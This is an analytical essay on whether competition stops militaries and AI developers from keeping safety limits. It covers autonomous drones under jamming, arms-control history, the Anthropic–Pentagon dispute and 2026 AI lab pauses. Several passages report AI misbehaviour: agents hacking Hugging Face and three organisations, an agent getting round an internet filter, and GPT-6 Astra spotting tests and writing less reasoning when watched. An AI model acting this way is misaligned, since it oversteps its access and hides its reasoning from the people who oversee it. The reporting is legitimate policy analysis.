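The comparison assumes that there will be a war, because the 99% is the chance of losing one. If the chance of war is only 20% whatever the leader decides, the threshold falls from 5.4 to about 1.1, and anyone who thinks extinction even a fifth worse than defeat should hold back, though a state that looks weak may invite an attack. Limits should be agreed before a war, because an agreement would change few decisions once war is certain. If both sides held back, the leader's chance of losing might fall to 50%, but going ahead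 alone would then make victory almost certain. If that left a 1% chance of defeat, the threshold would be 4.9, only slightly below 5.4.

Hendrycks and colleagues cite President Kennedy as evidence about real leaders. He reportedly put the odds of nuclear war during the Cuban missile crisis "somewhere between one out of three and even". Kennedy ran a very large risk to avoid a strategic setback, but a nuclear war in 1962 would not necessarily have caused extinction, and he ended the crisis with a bargain that included a secret promise to remove American missiles from Turkey.

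Other leaders have accepted defeat while holding nuclear weapons in reserve. The political scientist Nina Tannenwald (2009), in *Nuclear weapons and the Vietnam War*, writes that the United States "chose to lose a humiliating and destructive war" rather than use its nuclear weapons. In *The Nuclear Taboo*, she notes that the Soviet Union did not use them to avoid defeat in Afghanistan either. She attributes such restraint largely to a taboo. History Today's *The Nuclear Taboo* emphasises the American need to preserve alliances, and describes American worries about China, which had 170,000 troops in North Vietnam by 1967. On either explanation, these governments would not accept just any danger to avoid defeat. However, neither superpower was fighting for its existence, so the cases are weak evidence of what a government would do with enemy tanks outside its capital.

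A leader's interests may also differ from the country's. Prorok, who studies how wars end, argues that leaders whom the public holds responsible for a war are more likely to be punished if it goes badly, which gives them a reason to "gamble for resurrection" by prolonging a losing war in the hope of turning it around. For a president who expects prison after a surrender, defeat may be close to the worst possible outcome, even if most citizens would survive it.

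The closest case to Hendrycks and his co-authors' example is the fear that the first atomic test would ignite the atmosphere. Arthur Compton, who said that Nazi slavery would be better than taking that chance, told an interviewer in 1959 that he had approved the test after calculating odds of slightly less than one in three million, according to Horgan's *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth*. Nautilus gives the limit as three in a million. A 10% risk is more than 30,000 times larger than even that. But the physicist Hans Bethe said that the interviewer had completely misunderstood Compton, and that there had been no chance of the atmosphere igniting. Compton's remark is good evidence of what one scientist thought he should have done, but poor evidence of what a government would have done with a 10% risk, because nobody had to make that choice.

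### From jamming to autonomy

Once a person activates it, an autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets without anyone approving each strike. Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) points out that many military drones are not autonomous and that some autonomous weapons don't use AI. The safety limit in dispute is usually a requirement that a person choose or approve each target. In the war in Ukraine, radio jamming has made this limit a military disadvantage.

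The operator of an ordinary attack drone watches its video and steers it by radio. The enemy can broadcast noise on the same frequencies, which cuts the link, and the drone is usually lost. Changing frequencies helps only until the enemy finds the new ones. By 2025, both sides in Ukraine were also flying drones that trailed a fibre-optic cable, which radio noise cannot jam. The cable keeps a person in control, but it is heavy, limits the drone's range and can snag. The remaining option is to let the drone's computer take over when the link fails.

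How much a drone's computer has to decide depends on when jamming cuts the link to its operator. Suppose a drone flies at 20 metres a second and a jammer covers the last 500 metres. The drone then flies without its operator for 25 seconds and only has to follow a vehicle the operator has already chosen. If the jammer covers the last 5 kilometres, the drone flies without its operator for over four minutes. The operator may never have seen a target, in which case the drone must find one by itself or fail.

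Suppose a piloted drone hits its target 50% of the time if the link holds and never if it fails, while an autonomous drone hits 20% of the time whether or not the link holds. If the enemy jams 30% of flights, the piloted drone succeeds 35% of the time and is the better choice. If the enemy jams 90%, it succeeds 5% of the time, and the autonomous drone is four times as effective. The two are equal when the enemy jams 60%. Premise 2, that the limit reduces performance enough to change the ranking, can therefore be false at the start of a campaign and true a few months later, without any change in the drones. Hendrycks and colleagues add that remote control requires many human operators, so an army short of people has a second reason to abandon remote control.

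There is limited public evidence that armies have used weapons that identify and attack targets without human involvement. On 10 June 2026, a report claimed that Ukrainian forces had used ten "Terminator" drones that did so. The Ukrainian drone developer Alexander Kokhanovskyy said the drones had lost their communications link and relied on their own AI. They reportedly killed Russian soldiers. Homeland Security News Wire's *When Weapons Can Learn, Humans Need to Stay in Control* describes this case and another from July, in which a Russian drone killed three civilians in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia. Investigators found cameras and an Nvidia chip in the wreckage but apparently no antenna, and Ukrainian air defence commanders concluded that the drone had guided itself.

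The June account is a developer's claim about the kind of product he makes. The July account rests on physical evidence, which is better, but it comes from one side in the war. A missing antenna is strong evidence that nobody was steering the drone by radio at the end. It doesn't prove that the drone chose its own target, because a drone can use cameras to find its way to coordinates that someone entered before launch. Neither case shows how effective these drones are. To measure that, somebody independent would have to count failures as well as hits and compare them with those of piloted drones under the same jamming.

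Armies elsewhere have used AI mainly to find targets faster. US Central Command claimed to have struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of its operation against Iran in early 2026, a pace that AI systems helped it achieve. That figure doesn't show how many of the targets were the right ones. According to *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), Israeli officers reportedly set a threshold above which an AI system may mark a person as a target. Setting a threshold once is far quicker than examining every case, but it means officers don't judge individual cases, much as a trading firm may approve a strategy without reviewing each order.

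### Why commanders want limits too

An autonomous weapon can attack its own side. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, American Patriot air defence batteries, which identify and track aircraft largely automatically, shot down a British and an American jet, killing three airmen. The danger depends heavily on where a commander uses such a weapon. Suppose a drone correctly identifies vehicles as enemy or friendly 95% of the time and attacks every vehicle it identifies as enemy. About 0.6% of its attacks would hit its own side if one vehicle in ten were friendly, rising to about 32% if nine in ten were.

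A commander therefore has good reason to confine the drone to an area well beyond the front line, whatever the enemy does. The same reasoning applies to civilians, but the commander has less self-interest in protecting them because the harm falls on other people.

Weapons may also behave differently in battle than in tests, because the enemy uses camouflage and decoys to deceive them. Testing is even harder if a system keeps learning after release, since the version in the field is no longer the one a laboratory certified. Developers know about such problems. The US Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, surveyed officials on ten of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects. Six of the ten said their teams had identified risks in using the system in operations, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report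 shows* (2026).

People who know about a risk do not always limit the system. Four of the ten officials said that their project's requirements did not match the Pentagon's principles for responsible AI, and three didn't know whether anyone would monitor the system once it was in use. The office that teaches those principles had filled three of its ten positions. The survey is small, and some of the projects were at an early stage. Neglect would explain its results as well as competition would, as was true of Knight Capital's missing controls.

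The worst accidents could start or widen a war. In 1983, a Soviet warning system reported that the United States had launched several nuclear missiles. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, judged it a false alarm and did not report an attack to his superiors. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that if both sides had let computers retaliate automatically, one error could have set off a "flash war" that was over before anyone understood how it began. *The AI Risk Spectrum* describes tests in which AI models recommended rapid escalation in simulated conflicts, sometimes including nuclear strikes. The tests did not involve deployed military systems, but they give little reason to expect an AI system to be as cautious as Petrov was.

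A state that waits for a human decision may fear that a surprise attack will destroy its forces before it can retaliate. It can reduce that fear without automating the decision, for example by keeping some missiles on submarines that would survive the attack. It then has hours or days to respond, so waiting for a human decision puts it at almost no disadvantage. A drone pilot whose link is about to fail has no comparable way to gain time.

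Premise 1, that the best performer takes nearly everything, is doubtful for most wars. When Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced a new command for autonomous weapons in September 2026, he named the project after the Battle of Agincourt, where English longbows helped a smaller army beat the French in 1415. He did not mention that France went on to win that war, as Vincent (2026) points out in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*. Supplies, allies, morale and the ability to copy the enemy's inventions also decide wars, and the United States lost in Vietnam despite an enormous technical advantage. So a state can accept a somewhat worse drone without losing the war. People who expect superintelligence to bring a sudden and total advantage would call it an exception, but their argument doesn't apply to the drones armies use now.

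### Limits that held and limits that failed

States have sometimes given up weapons that worked. In 1995 they agreed to ban lasers designed to blind people permanently, before any army had used them on a large scale. The ban has largely held. Armies lost little by it, since they have many other ways to disable a soldier and could still use lasers to measure distances and guide bombs.

The history of poison gas is less consistent. European states had promised in 1899 not to fire shells that spread it, but Germany released chlorine from cylinders in 1915, and Britain and France soon used gas too. A 1925 treaty banned its use but let states keep stocks. During the Second World War, Germany and Britain both had large stocks but did not use them against each other's armies, in part because each expected the other to retaliate with gas. Italy used gas against Ethiopia in the 1930s, and Iraq used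 it against Iran in the 1980s, when Ethiopia and Iran had little or no ability to retaliate with gas.

In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union signed a treaty limiting defences against long-range missiles. Each feared that an opponent with good defences might strike first, and each could have responded to such defences by building more missiles. Satellites could detect the large radars that these defences need. American officials found an illegal Soviet radar in 1983, and the Soviet government eventually admitted the breach and dismantled the radar. The treaty lasted until 2002, when the United States withdrew because it wanted a defence against countries such as North Korea, which the treaty did not bind.

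| Limit | Military value of what states gave up | Could rivals see a breach? | Likely retaliation | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blinding lasers, since 1995 | Low | Yes, from the injuries | Modest | Largely held |
| Gas between the main armies in Europe, 1939–45 | Moderate | Yes, at once | Severe | Held |
| Gas against Ethiopia and Iran | Moderate | Yes | Weak | Failed |
| Missile defence, 1972–2002 | High | Yes, usually years ahead | More missiles | Held for 30 years |

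Limits have lasted when the weapon was not very useful, or when rivals could see a breach or punish it severely. Visibility alone did not protect Ethiopia or Iran. A limit can also fail without anyone cheating, as the missile treaty shows, if a country outside the agreement changes what its members need.

A general limit on autonomous weapons does badly on all these conditions. Autonomy is valuable where jamming is heavy. An army can add it through software, and a drone with an antenna looks the same whether or not a person chose the target. Retaliation in kind is a weak threat because the enemy probably wants autonomous drones anyway. A ban on letting AI systems decide to launch nuclear weapons has better prospects because the military gain is small and a mistake could destroy the state that made it. A breach of that ban would be just as hard to detect, however.

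However, people have wrongly predicted before that a useful weapon would become ordinary. In the 1950s John Foster Dulles, the US secretary of state, accepted "the ultimate inevitability" that small nuclear weapons would gain conventional status. The chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff predicted in 1956 that the whole world would come to accept their use. Tannenwald contrasts these forecasts with the revulsion that nuclear weapons came to inspire. Campaigners hope for a similar stigma against autonomous weapons, but the use of these weapons is much harder to recognise than a nuclear explosion.

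### American policy and the UN talks

The Pentagon's main rule on autonomous weapons, Directive 3000.09, requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force, but the phrase has lacked a clear definition. The directive does not require a person to approve each strike. In June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a draft law that would make the rule more specific. Its requirements include human supervision, a way to stop the weapon or take manual control, and records of how it selected its targets, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). The draft would also forbid AI systems from deciding to launch a nuclear weapon, but it urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of autonomous weapons and AI.

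Drones are hardest to supervise in the conditions that make autonomy attractive, since a drone that has lost its link cannot receive an order to stop. Designers could make it abandon the attack when the link fails, but then jamming would still defeat it. They could also restrict it beforehand to a certain area, period and type of target, which would keep some human judgment in the decision without requiring a connection.

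The administration has put most of its effort into speed. In June, Weaver (2026) reported in *Trump orders military to accelerate use of artificial intelligence* that President Trump had ordered the armed forces and security agencies to adopt AI faster. Hegseth's new Autonomous Warfare Command is to bring the services' scattered drone programmes under one four-star headquarters. A memo of 30 November set deadlines of 7 January 2027 for choosing its commander and 1 October 2027 for its first operations. The president can create the command himself, but some of the purchasing powers Hegseth wants may need a new law, according to National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt*. Vincent reports that the project's leaders expect the defense secretary to delegate powers he already has if Congress does not act.

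International talks have moved more slowly. In October 2026, 163 states voted in the UN General Assembly for negotiations on rules for autonomous weapons. The United States, Russia, Belarus, Israel and North Korea voted against, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN chief urges 'action' to rein in 'merciless' autonomous weapons* (2026). The following month, members of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which includes the ban on blinding lasers, met in Geneva for its five-yearly review. Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026) asked them to give negotiators one year to write a binding protocol that would ban some autonomous weapons and regulate others.

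UN negotiations on autonomous weapons produced no binding treaty, but the parties agreed to give a group of government experts two years to develop an "instrument" and recommend whether it should be legally binding, as Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026) reports. The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called this a significant achievement and said a binding treaty remained possible. The International Committee of the Red Cross regretted a missed opportunity. Russia obstructed stricter limits and the United States did not support binding rules, according to a summary of the Guardian's reporting in LB.ua's *Росія заблокувала домовленість про обмеження автономної зброї під час переговорів в ООН* (2026).

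The convention works by consensus, so any one of its 128 members can block a decision. A majority could write a treaty elsewhere, as many states did for landmines in the 1990s. But the countries most interested in autonomous weapons could stay out, and the treaty would then mostly bind states with little to give up.

Ukraine was among the states that supported a protocol or were open to one, although it needs autonomous drones more urgently than almost any other country. A country in a trust dilemma would take that position, because it might gladly give up such drones if its enemy did too. But Ukraine risks little by supporting a treaty that Russia is sure to block, so its position doesn't prove that it would accept the limit.

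### Anthropic and the Pentagon

A dispute in 2026 tested whether a company can keep a limit that its military customer rejects. Anthropic was the first leading AI developer to put its models on classified government networks, and it had a $200 million contract with the Department of Defense, which the administration calls the Department of War. The company refused to let anyone use its Claude models for mass domestic surveillance of Americans or in fully autonomous weapons. The department demanded "all lawful use" without these exceptions. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* describes what followed in detail.

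Both sides based their arguments on reliability. Anthropic held that current models are not reliable enough to select and attack targets without a person. The department replied, in effect, that a model that may refuse an order is not reliable either. According to *Claude’s Ethical Limits Just Lost to Pentagon Procurement Law* (2026), a conservative commentary from PJ Media, the court record describes Claude refusing some government requests that involved threat assessments, classified documents and intercepted messages about violence. Anthropic had built a version called Claude Gov to handle more of this work, but kept its two restrictions.

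On 27 February, Trump and Hegseth announced that they would remove Anthropic from the government's supply chain. Four days later, Hegseth formally declared the company a supply chain risk. His department then ordered the removal of its products within 180 days and barred contractors from using them in defence work.

Competitors were ready to replace Anthropic. xAI had already agreed to let the department use its models in classified systems for all lawful purposes. OpenAI announced an agreement for classified work within hours of the action against Anthropic. OpenAI said it shared Anthropic's objections to mass surveillance and autonomous weapons, but its published terms also allowed all lawful purposes. They barred its models from independently controlling autonomous weapons only where law or department policy required human control, so the department could weaken this limit by changing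 its own policy.

Anthropic challenged the government under two laws and got different results. On 27 August, a federal court in California set aside a designation under a law that defines a supply chain risk as sabotage or subversion by an adversary. The judge held that enforcing contract terms in good faith did not fit that definition. On 25 September, the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the exclusion by two votes to one under a broader law, which covers "any person" who might "manipulate" a product. The majority treated training Claude to refuse certain tasks as manipulation. It had "no reason to doubt" the company's noble intentions, but wrote that the law depends on "what Anthropic does, not why", as quoted in ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). The dissenting judge thought this reading stretched "manipulate" beyond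 what Congress meant.

In October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and on 18 November the administration urged the court to refuse, according to *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (Foretek, 2026). In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expects a rehearing because the full court has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

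Anthropic lost its position as a military supplier in the dispute, including a contract worth $200 million. The full loss is probably higher, since defence contractors that have to avoid Claude in some of their work may find it simpler to stop using it altogether. However, the appeals court's ruling does not bar other government agencies from using Claude, and the company was healthy enough to list its shares in November. For military sales alone, the dispute supports premises 1 to 3, because the supplier with the limit lost all of that business to rivals. But Anthropic as a whole could afford the limit and kept it, contrary to the conclusion that no actor will.

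In a brief supporting a rehearing, 17 former national security officials argued that the government could also lose access to Claude Mythos because of the ruling. The model has advanced cybersecurity abilities, and the Pentagon was still interested in it. MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement* quotes their warning that no company can keep a promise to develop AI safely if "any safeguard DOD dislikes" may bring such a designation. The officials were arguing for one side, but the incentive they describe is real. In the trust dilemma between two firms, each got 3 if both limited their systems and 2 if it alone dropped the limit. If a customer takes between 1 and 2 points from every firm with a limit, the game becomes a prisoner's dilemma, in which even firms that fully trust each other drop the limit.

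## What AI developers have done under competition

Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon concerned a single customer. The larger competition is among developers, and in 2026 both Anthropic and OpenAI slowed parts of their work while competing with each other. How much this counts against the pessimistic argument depends on whether premise 1 is true and the best performer takes nearly everything. If the rewards are shared more evenly, a company gives up much less by holding back.

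### How long a lead lasts

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, counted 17 changes of lead among the best models between February 2024 and June 2026. The median lead lasted about seven weeks, and models that anyone can download were only a few months behind. Several companies grew at once, whereas revenue would have swung from one company to another every couple of months if customers had given nearly all their money to the leader. Siddiqui (2026) reports in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* that OpenAI stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 plan in September 2026 because use of its latest model, GPT-6 Astra, was straining its computing capacity. That same month, Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, described Anthropic as winning the race, with two profitable quarters in a row.

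This is good but incomplete evidence that the market for AI models has not been winner-take-all. A ranking of released models leaves out models that companies haven't released. The lead may also rotate within a small group that shares most of the rewards, as it does among the fastest trading firms in London. Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, argues that Anthropic and OpenAI dominate the frontier and that other developers will struggle to catch up.

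A pessimist can also reply that past changes of lead are a poor guide to the future, because AI systems have begun to speed up AI research. In autumn 2026, the non-profit evaluator METR reviewed Anthropic's internal data and interviewed its staff. It estimated that the company's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, and its researchers believed that AI assistance was much of the reason, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. If each model speeds up the work on its successor, the leading developer might stay ahead permanently.

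Faster research alone would not have that effect. Suppose two developers follow the same path, one three months behind the other, and AI assistance doubles the research speed of any developer that reaches a certain level of capability. In the three months before the follower reaches that level, the leader does six months' worth of work at the old speed, so the gap in capability doubles. But the follower then speeds up too and stays three months behind. If research speed kept doubling, the gap in capability would keep growing while the gap in time stayed the same.

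A three-month lead would therefore become more valuable without becoming permanent. To make it permanent, the leader would have to stop the follower from taking the same path, perhaps by buying up the available computing power or by using its better system to sabotage the follower's work. Alternatively, three months might be long enough to gain a decisive advantage, such as a military one. Followers can also catch up in other ways, such as distillation, which is training a model on the outputs of a better one. Premise 1 has been false for the sale of AI models so far, but nobody has yet been able to test it for a race to automate research.

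### Pledges that depend on rivals

Some developers' safety policies take competitors into account. In earlier versions of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which covers how it will handle dangerous models, Anthropic pledged to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. It dropped that pledge in a complete rewrite that took effect on 24 February 2026. Under the new version, Anthropic would still delay development while it had a significant lead, but it no longer commits to doing so without one. The Next Web describes the company as having weakened its safety pledge.

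In 2025, OpenAI added a clause to its policy that allows it to relax its safety requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. 80,000 Hours' *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own* (2026) sums up the clause as "If someone else cuts corners, we might have to as well." OpenAI said that before relaxing its requirements it would confirm that the risks had changed, and that it would announce the adjustment publicly and keep its own safeguards more protective than the rival's. Google DeepMind similarly warned in its February 2025 policy that its adoption of the policy's measures might depend on whether others adopted similar ones.

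A conditional promise makes sense in a trust dilemma, but these clauses mostly let developers loosen their rules. If one developer releases a system carelessly, OpenAI can relax its rules, which may give Google DeepMind a reason to relax its own, but a careful release doesn't oblige anyone to tighten theirs. OpenAI's promise to stay more protective than the careless rival would limit how far its standards fall, if OpenAI kept to it under pressure.

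Anthropic's rewrite of its policy is evidence that the company took premises 2 and 3 seriously. It expected that some rivals would not wait and that it could lose its place if it waited without a lead. The policy still allows a leader to hold back unilaterally, and Anthropic was doing so when it adopted the policy. In October 2026, Amodei wrote that Anthropic had held back its Mythos model from February to June and had probably given up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead", as quoted by techtrenches.dev.

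Anthropic kept first place despite waiting. The public version of the model, Claude Fable 5, still ranked first in June, but rivals had used the time to get closer, and by late July OpenAI's best model was almost level. Amodei was defending his company when he estimated how much the wait had set it back, but his estimate is plausible. A developer with a lead of several months could wait four months and stay ahead, but the wait used up much of that lead.

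### OpenAI's two pauses and a shelved model

In July 2026, during a test of their hacking abilities, a group of OpenAI's agents broke into the computers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. On 18 August, OpenAI announced that it had paused for two weeks the reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) that prepares its latest models for release. It kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August, and six days later it began to release GPT-6 Astra.

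80,000 Hours calls the pause expensive and admirable, but objects to the release that followed. Researchers who tested Astra's safety found that, about half the time, it detected that it was being tested. When they told it that someone was reading its written reasoning, it wrote down much less. They told OpenAI that they could not determine whether the model was safe, and OpenAI released it anyway. A pause reduces the danger only if the developer is willing to extend it when the results are unclear.

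The August pause did not noticeably drive users away. Just over a week after the release began, OpenAI had more demand for its most expensive consumer plan than it could serve. A company short of computing power probably loses less revenue from a short delay than other companies would, since it could not have taken on many more customers during the delay. But it may still fall behind in research, because its competitors can keep training.

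OpenAI paused again in September. On 20 September, an agent in a training run got around a filter meant to keep it off the open internet and sent questions to an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped that run and, within days, paused all other training, testing and use of its most capable models that involved tools, such as web browsers. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*, likewise attributes the September delay to a model that gained unauthorised internet access. News came on 28 September that OpenAI was shelving GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release to the public in October. In internal tests, the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits.

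Anthropic did not hold back its products to match OpenAI's pause. It released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September, Sonnet 5.5 six days later, and new versions of Fable and Mythos on 9 November. But in its 26 October filing to investors, Anthropic said it had "recently" decided to delay the early training of a new model by more than a month, according to techtrenches.dev. The timing would fit a response to OpenAI's pause, but Anthropic said the delay was to protect the model from theft.

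On 30 November, OpenAI published *People must remain in control of the future*, by Sam Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman. According to Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026), they cited the competitive disadvantage from the September pause as a reason for common standards, which would let a developer be careful without falling behind. Outsiders can't easily check how large the disadvantage was, and a company that wants rules for its rivals has a reason to emphasise it. But if OpenAI's account is right, premise 2 was true of this pause and the company held back anyway. That would contradict the conclusion that no actor will accept a limit that puts it at a disadvantage, though the example only covers a few weeks after a frightening accident.

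### Anthropic's delay

Anthropic made its announcement on the same day as OpenAI. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay to pretraining, the long and expensive first stage in which a model learns from a huge amount of text. Anthropic would extend the delay if it was not satisfied with its progress by January.

Anthropic diverted staff as well as losing time. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company had already moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work and was moving over 100 more, including several senior leaders, from the teams that build its models. *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (UA.News, 2026) reports that the company also began training sensitive models on isolated computers and fixed more than 18,000 weaknesses in its internal systems. Smaller research projects continued, according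 to the same article, and Amodei expected them to make up for some of the lost time but by no means all.

Amodei also announced that after training any model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will wait 14 days before using it for research on making future models more capable. Safety research is exempt. He wants a law that would make every leading developer wait about 60 to 90 days after training a significantly more powerful model.

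How much such a wait slows a company down depends on how much better the new model is at research. If the new model makes research *s* times as fast as the old one, then *T* days with the old model accomplish what would take *T*/*s* days with the new one. The company therefore loses

*T* × (1 − 1/*s*) days

If a new model makes research 20% faster, a developer loses a little over two days by waiting 14 days to use it, and 15 days by waiting 90. If the model doubles the speed, the losses are 7 and 45 days. Assuming that each new model still speeds up research only moderately, Anthropic's voluntary limit delays it little now. The limit would delay it much more in the circumstances it exists to prevent, when models can greatly speed up the building of their successors. Accepting a 14-day wait today does not show that a company would accept a 90-day wait then.

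Anthropic's shares rose about 7% when the market opened after the announcement and closed 15.9% higher, but this is weak evidence that investors reward restraint. According to techtrenches.dev, the index company MSCI was adding Anthropic to its global indexes at that day's close, which forced index funds to buy the shares. Anthropic's value had also fallen from $2 trillion on its first day of trading to around $1.3 trillion, according to Scripps News, so part of the rise may have been a recovery. Investors had also known about a delay since the October filing. Still, a rise of that size makes it unlikely that investors saw the announcement as a serious loss.

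The delay did not affect the products Anthropic was already selling, and Anthropic had updated its best ones three weeks earlier. If customers do leave because of the delay, they will leave in 2027, when the next model arrives late. By early December, rivals had not had time to overtake Anthropic. OpenAI called for shared limits in a statement on 30 November but did not promise a matching delay.

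### One model at two levels of access

Developers have also limited the products they sell. The public version of GPT-6 Astra refuses advanced requests about cyberattacks, while a small group of vetted users can use more of its abilities. Anthropic similarly sells Fable to anyone but offers Mythos, the less restricted version of the same model, only to selected partners.

Vetting customers reduces the revenue a developer loses by limiting a capability. Suppose advanced security work accounts for 4% of what customers would pay for a model. A developer that blocks this work for everyone loses that 4%. If it can approve the customers who account for three quarters of that spending, it loses only 1%, plus the cost of checking customers. These figures are illustrative. Fable 5 ranked first on a general index despite its diversions, which also suggests that the loss on general work is small.

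Some customers lose far more than others. A bank's security department may pass the vetting and lose nothing, while a self-employed security tester who fails it may lose most of what made the model worth buying, and can switch to a rival's model or one that anyone can download. A developer that sold mainly to such testers could not afford the limit.

The two leading developers adopted much the same arrangement, and neither tried to win customers by offering its models' full hacking abilities to everyone. One may have copied the other, or each may have wanted to avoid being the company whose model helped to shut down a hospital. Competition between them did not remove this limit in 2026, which is decent evidence against the pessimistic argument as it applies to products whose dangerous uses bring in little of the revenue.

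A company that limits what it sells can still use the unlimited model itself. Anthropic's researchers, for example, did not need to pass the vetting process for customers. The pessimist worries most about a race to automate AI research, and a developer gives up nothing in that race by selling the public a restricted model. Anthropic's 14-day wait is more relevant because it restricts the company's own use of its best model, but outsiders are less likely to notice if the company breaks it.

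### Other reasons to hold back

The companies say they slowed down for safety. They also had other reasons, and restraint that serves a company's own interests may end when those interests change.

Anthropic's critics most often explain the delay as publicity. Karpf notes that when Amodei called for a slower pace in September, Anthropic was winning and preparing to sell its shares. techtrenches.dev adds that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original training date or will see the day training starts. But Anthropic first disclosed the delay as a risk in its October filing, where a false statement could have brought legal trouble. Even techtrenches.dev accepts that Anthropic probably moved something. Publicity may explain why Amodei presented the delay so prominently, but it doesn't explain well why the delay happened.

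Fear of liability explains OpenAI's pauses better than Anthropic's delay. Both of OpenAI's pauses followed security failures, and a company whose agents have just broken into someone else's computers has good legal reasons to stop and check the rest. Anthropic had such incidents too, and disclosed on 30 July that its systems had hacked three organisations, according to KTVU. But its delay came four months later, in November. Anthropic also had a commercial motive, since someone who stole the model's weights, the numbers that a model learns in training, could use its work without paying for it. That motive holds whether or not its rivals protect their own weights.

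A spare lead would also explain much of Anthropic's conduct. Its policy since February commits it to waiting only when it is well ahead, and it delayed training soon after METR found it working about twice as fast as the year before. This explanation implies that Anthropic would speed up again if a rival came close. OpenAI's pause in September is harder to explain this way, because Anthropic was beating it at the time, according to Karpf. So a spare lead can't be the only reason developers hold back.

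Restraint may also help a company hire and keep researchers. The Business Times' *‘Gambling with our lives’* (2026) reports that more than 1,000 employees of the major AI companies signed a petition in late July 2026 asking for a mechanism to slow AI development, and that several safety researchers resigned from leading developers around that time. One of the researchers who resigned, Jacob Coxon, accused Anthropic and OpenAI of gambling with people's lives. Amodei claims that competition for staff can push companies towards safety, in what he calls a "race to the top". He writes that when recruits tell the companies they turned down that they chose Anthropic for a particular safety practice, those companies soon take more interest in it.

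If he is right, some safety limits have a negative safety tax, because the people they attract help the company more than the limits hurt it. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Zvi likes this mechanism but suspects that some candidates mention safety because they think Anthropic wants to hear it. He also objects that a company must stay near the front to have much of this influence, which gives its rivals another competitor to race against. Amodei concedes that being ahead speeds up the whole field.

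The last explanation is that the developers want to form a cartel. If they agree to slow down together, they can all save money on research without any of them losing its place, much as two advertisers gain if both stop advertising. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, accused Anthropic in 2025 of "regulatory capture", meaning that it wanted to shape the rules to protect itself from competitors. The economist Alex Tabarrok replies that real regulatory capture happens slowly and mostly in private, whereas this debate is public and most people are wary of the industry, according to UA.News.

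Tabarrok's reply is fair but incomplete. A draft bill that Anthropic had been promoting in Congress leaked in October 2026, so part of the company's effort was private. A cartel also does not explain why a company would slow down before any agreement existed, since its rivals could then take its customers, though it could explain why the company would ask for a binding agreement afterwards.

### Trying to agree on a common pace

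Amodei has asked for such an agreement twice. In September, Amodei (2026) proposed three steps in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. First, each developer would give outside evaluators, such as METR, the same kind of access its employees have. Second, developers in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress. Third, democratic governments would try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed only to the first step and made the second and third depend on others.

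Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026) objected that Anthropic had promised only to let others watch it, not to slow down. This was accurate in September, but Anthropic has since delayed its training. Being watched is also useful in a trust dilemma, because an evaluator inside Anthropic can tell OpenAI whether Anthropic is keeping its word.

OpenAI promised to give evaluators similar access, and the heads of xAI and Google DeepMind endorsed Amodei's proposal within two days. But Zvi writes that the companies have not given evaluators the full employee-like access Amodei described, partly because they want to protect their trade secrets. Endorsing the proposal also does not commit a company to slowing down. Altman expressed premise 3 shortly before the essay appeared. According to The Business Times, he told OpenAI's staff that the company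 might slow its work together with several competitors, but that some might refuse.

American antitrust law is another obstacle. If two competitors agree to release fewer or weaker products, a court may treat the agreement as illegal even if they made it for safety. The law still allows a company to slow down alone or hire an auditor. Amodei describes some forms of coordination as "legally challenging" and says they will need government support. According to The Free Press Journal's *'We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity'*, Altman replied that companies need not wait for an antitrust exemption before improving safety. He cited OpenAI's safety cases, which are written arguments that a system is safe and which the company now prepares before major training runs.

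Both may be right, because they address different measures. Each developer can write a safety case on its own, but an agreement on speed that binds all rivals is the kind that most needs legal permission. Without that permission, developers can only slow down separately and hope that others follow.

President Trump, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September. The companies promised internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee on safety. The accord is voluntary, no court can enforce it, and it doesn't limit how fast they develop AI. Several rivals made the same promises, so none of them loses much by keeping them. That made the accord easy to sign, so the signatures are weak evidence that the companies would accept greater sacrifices.

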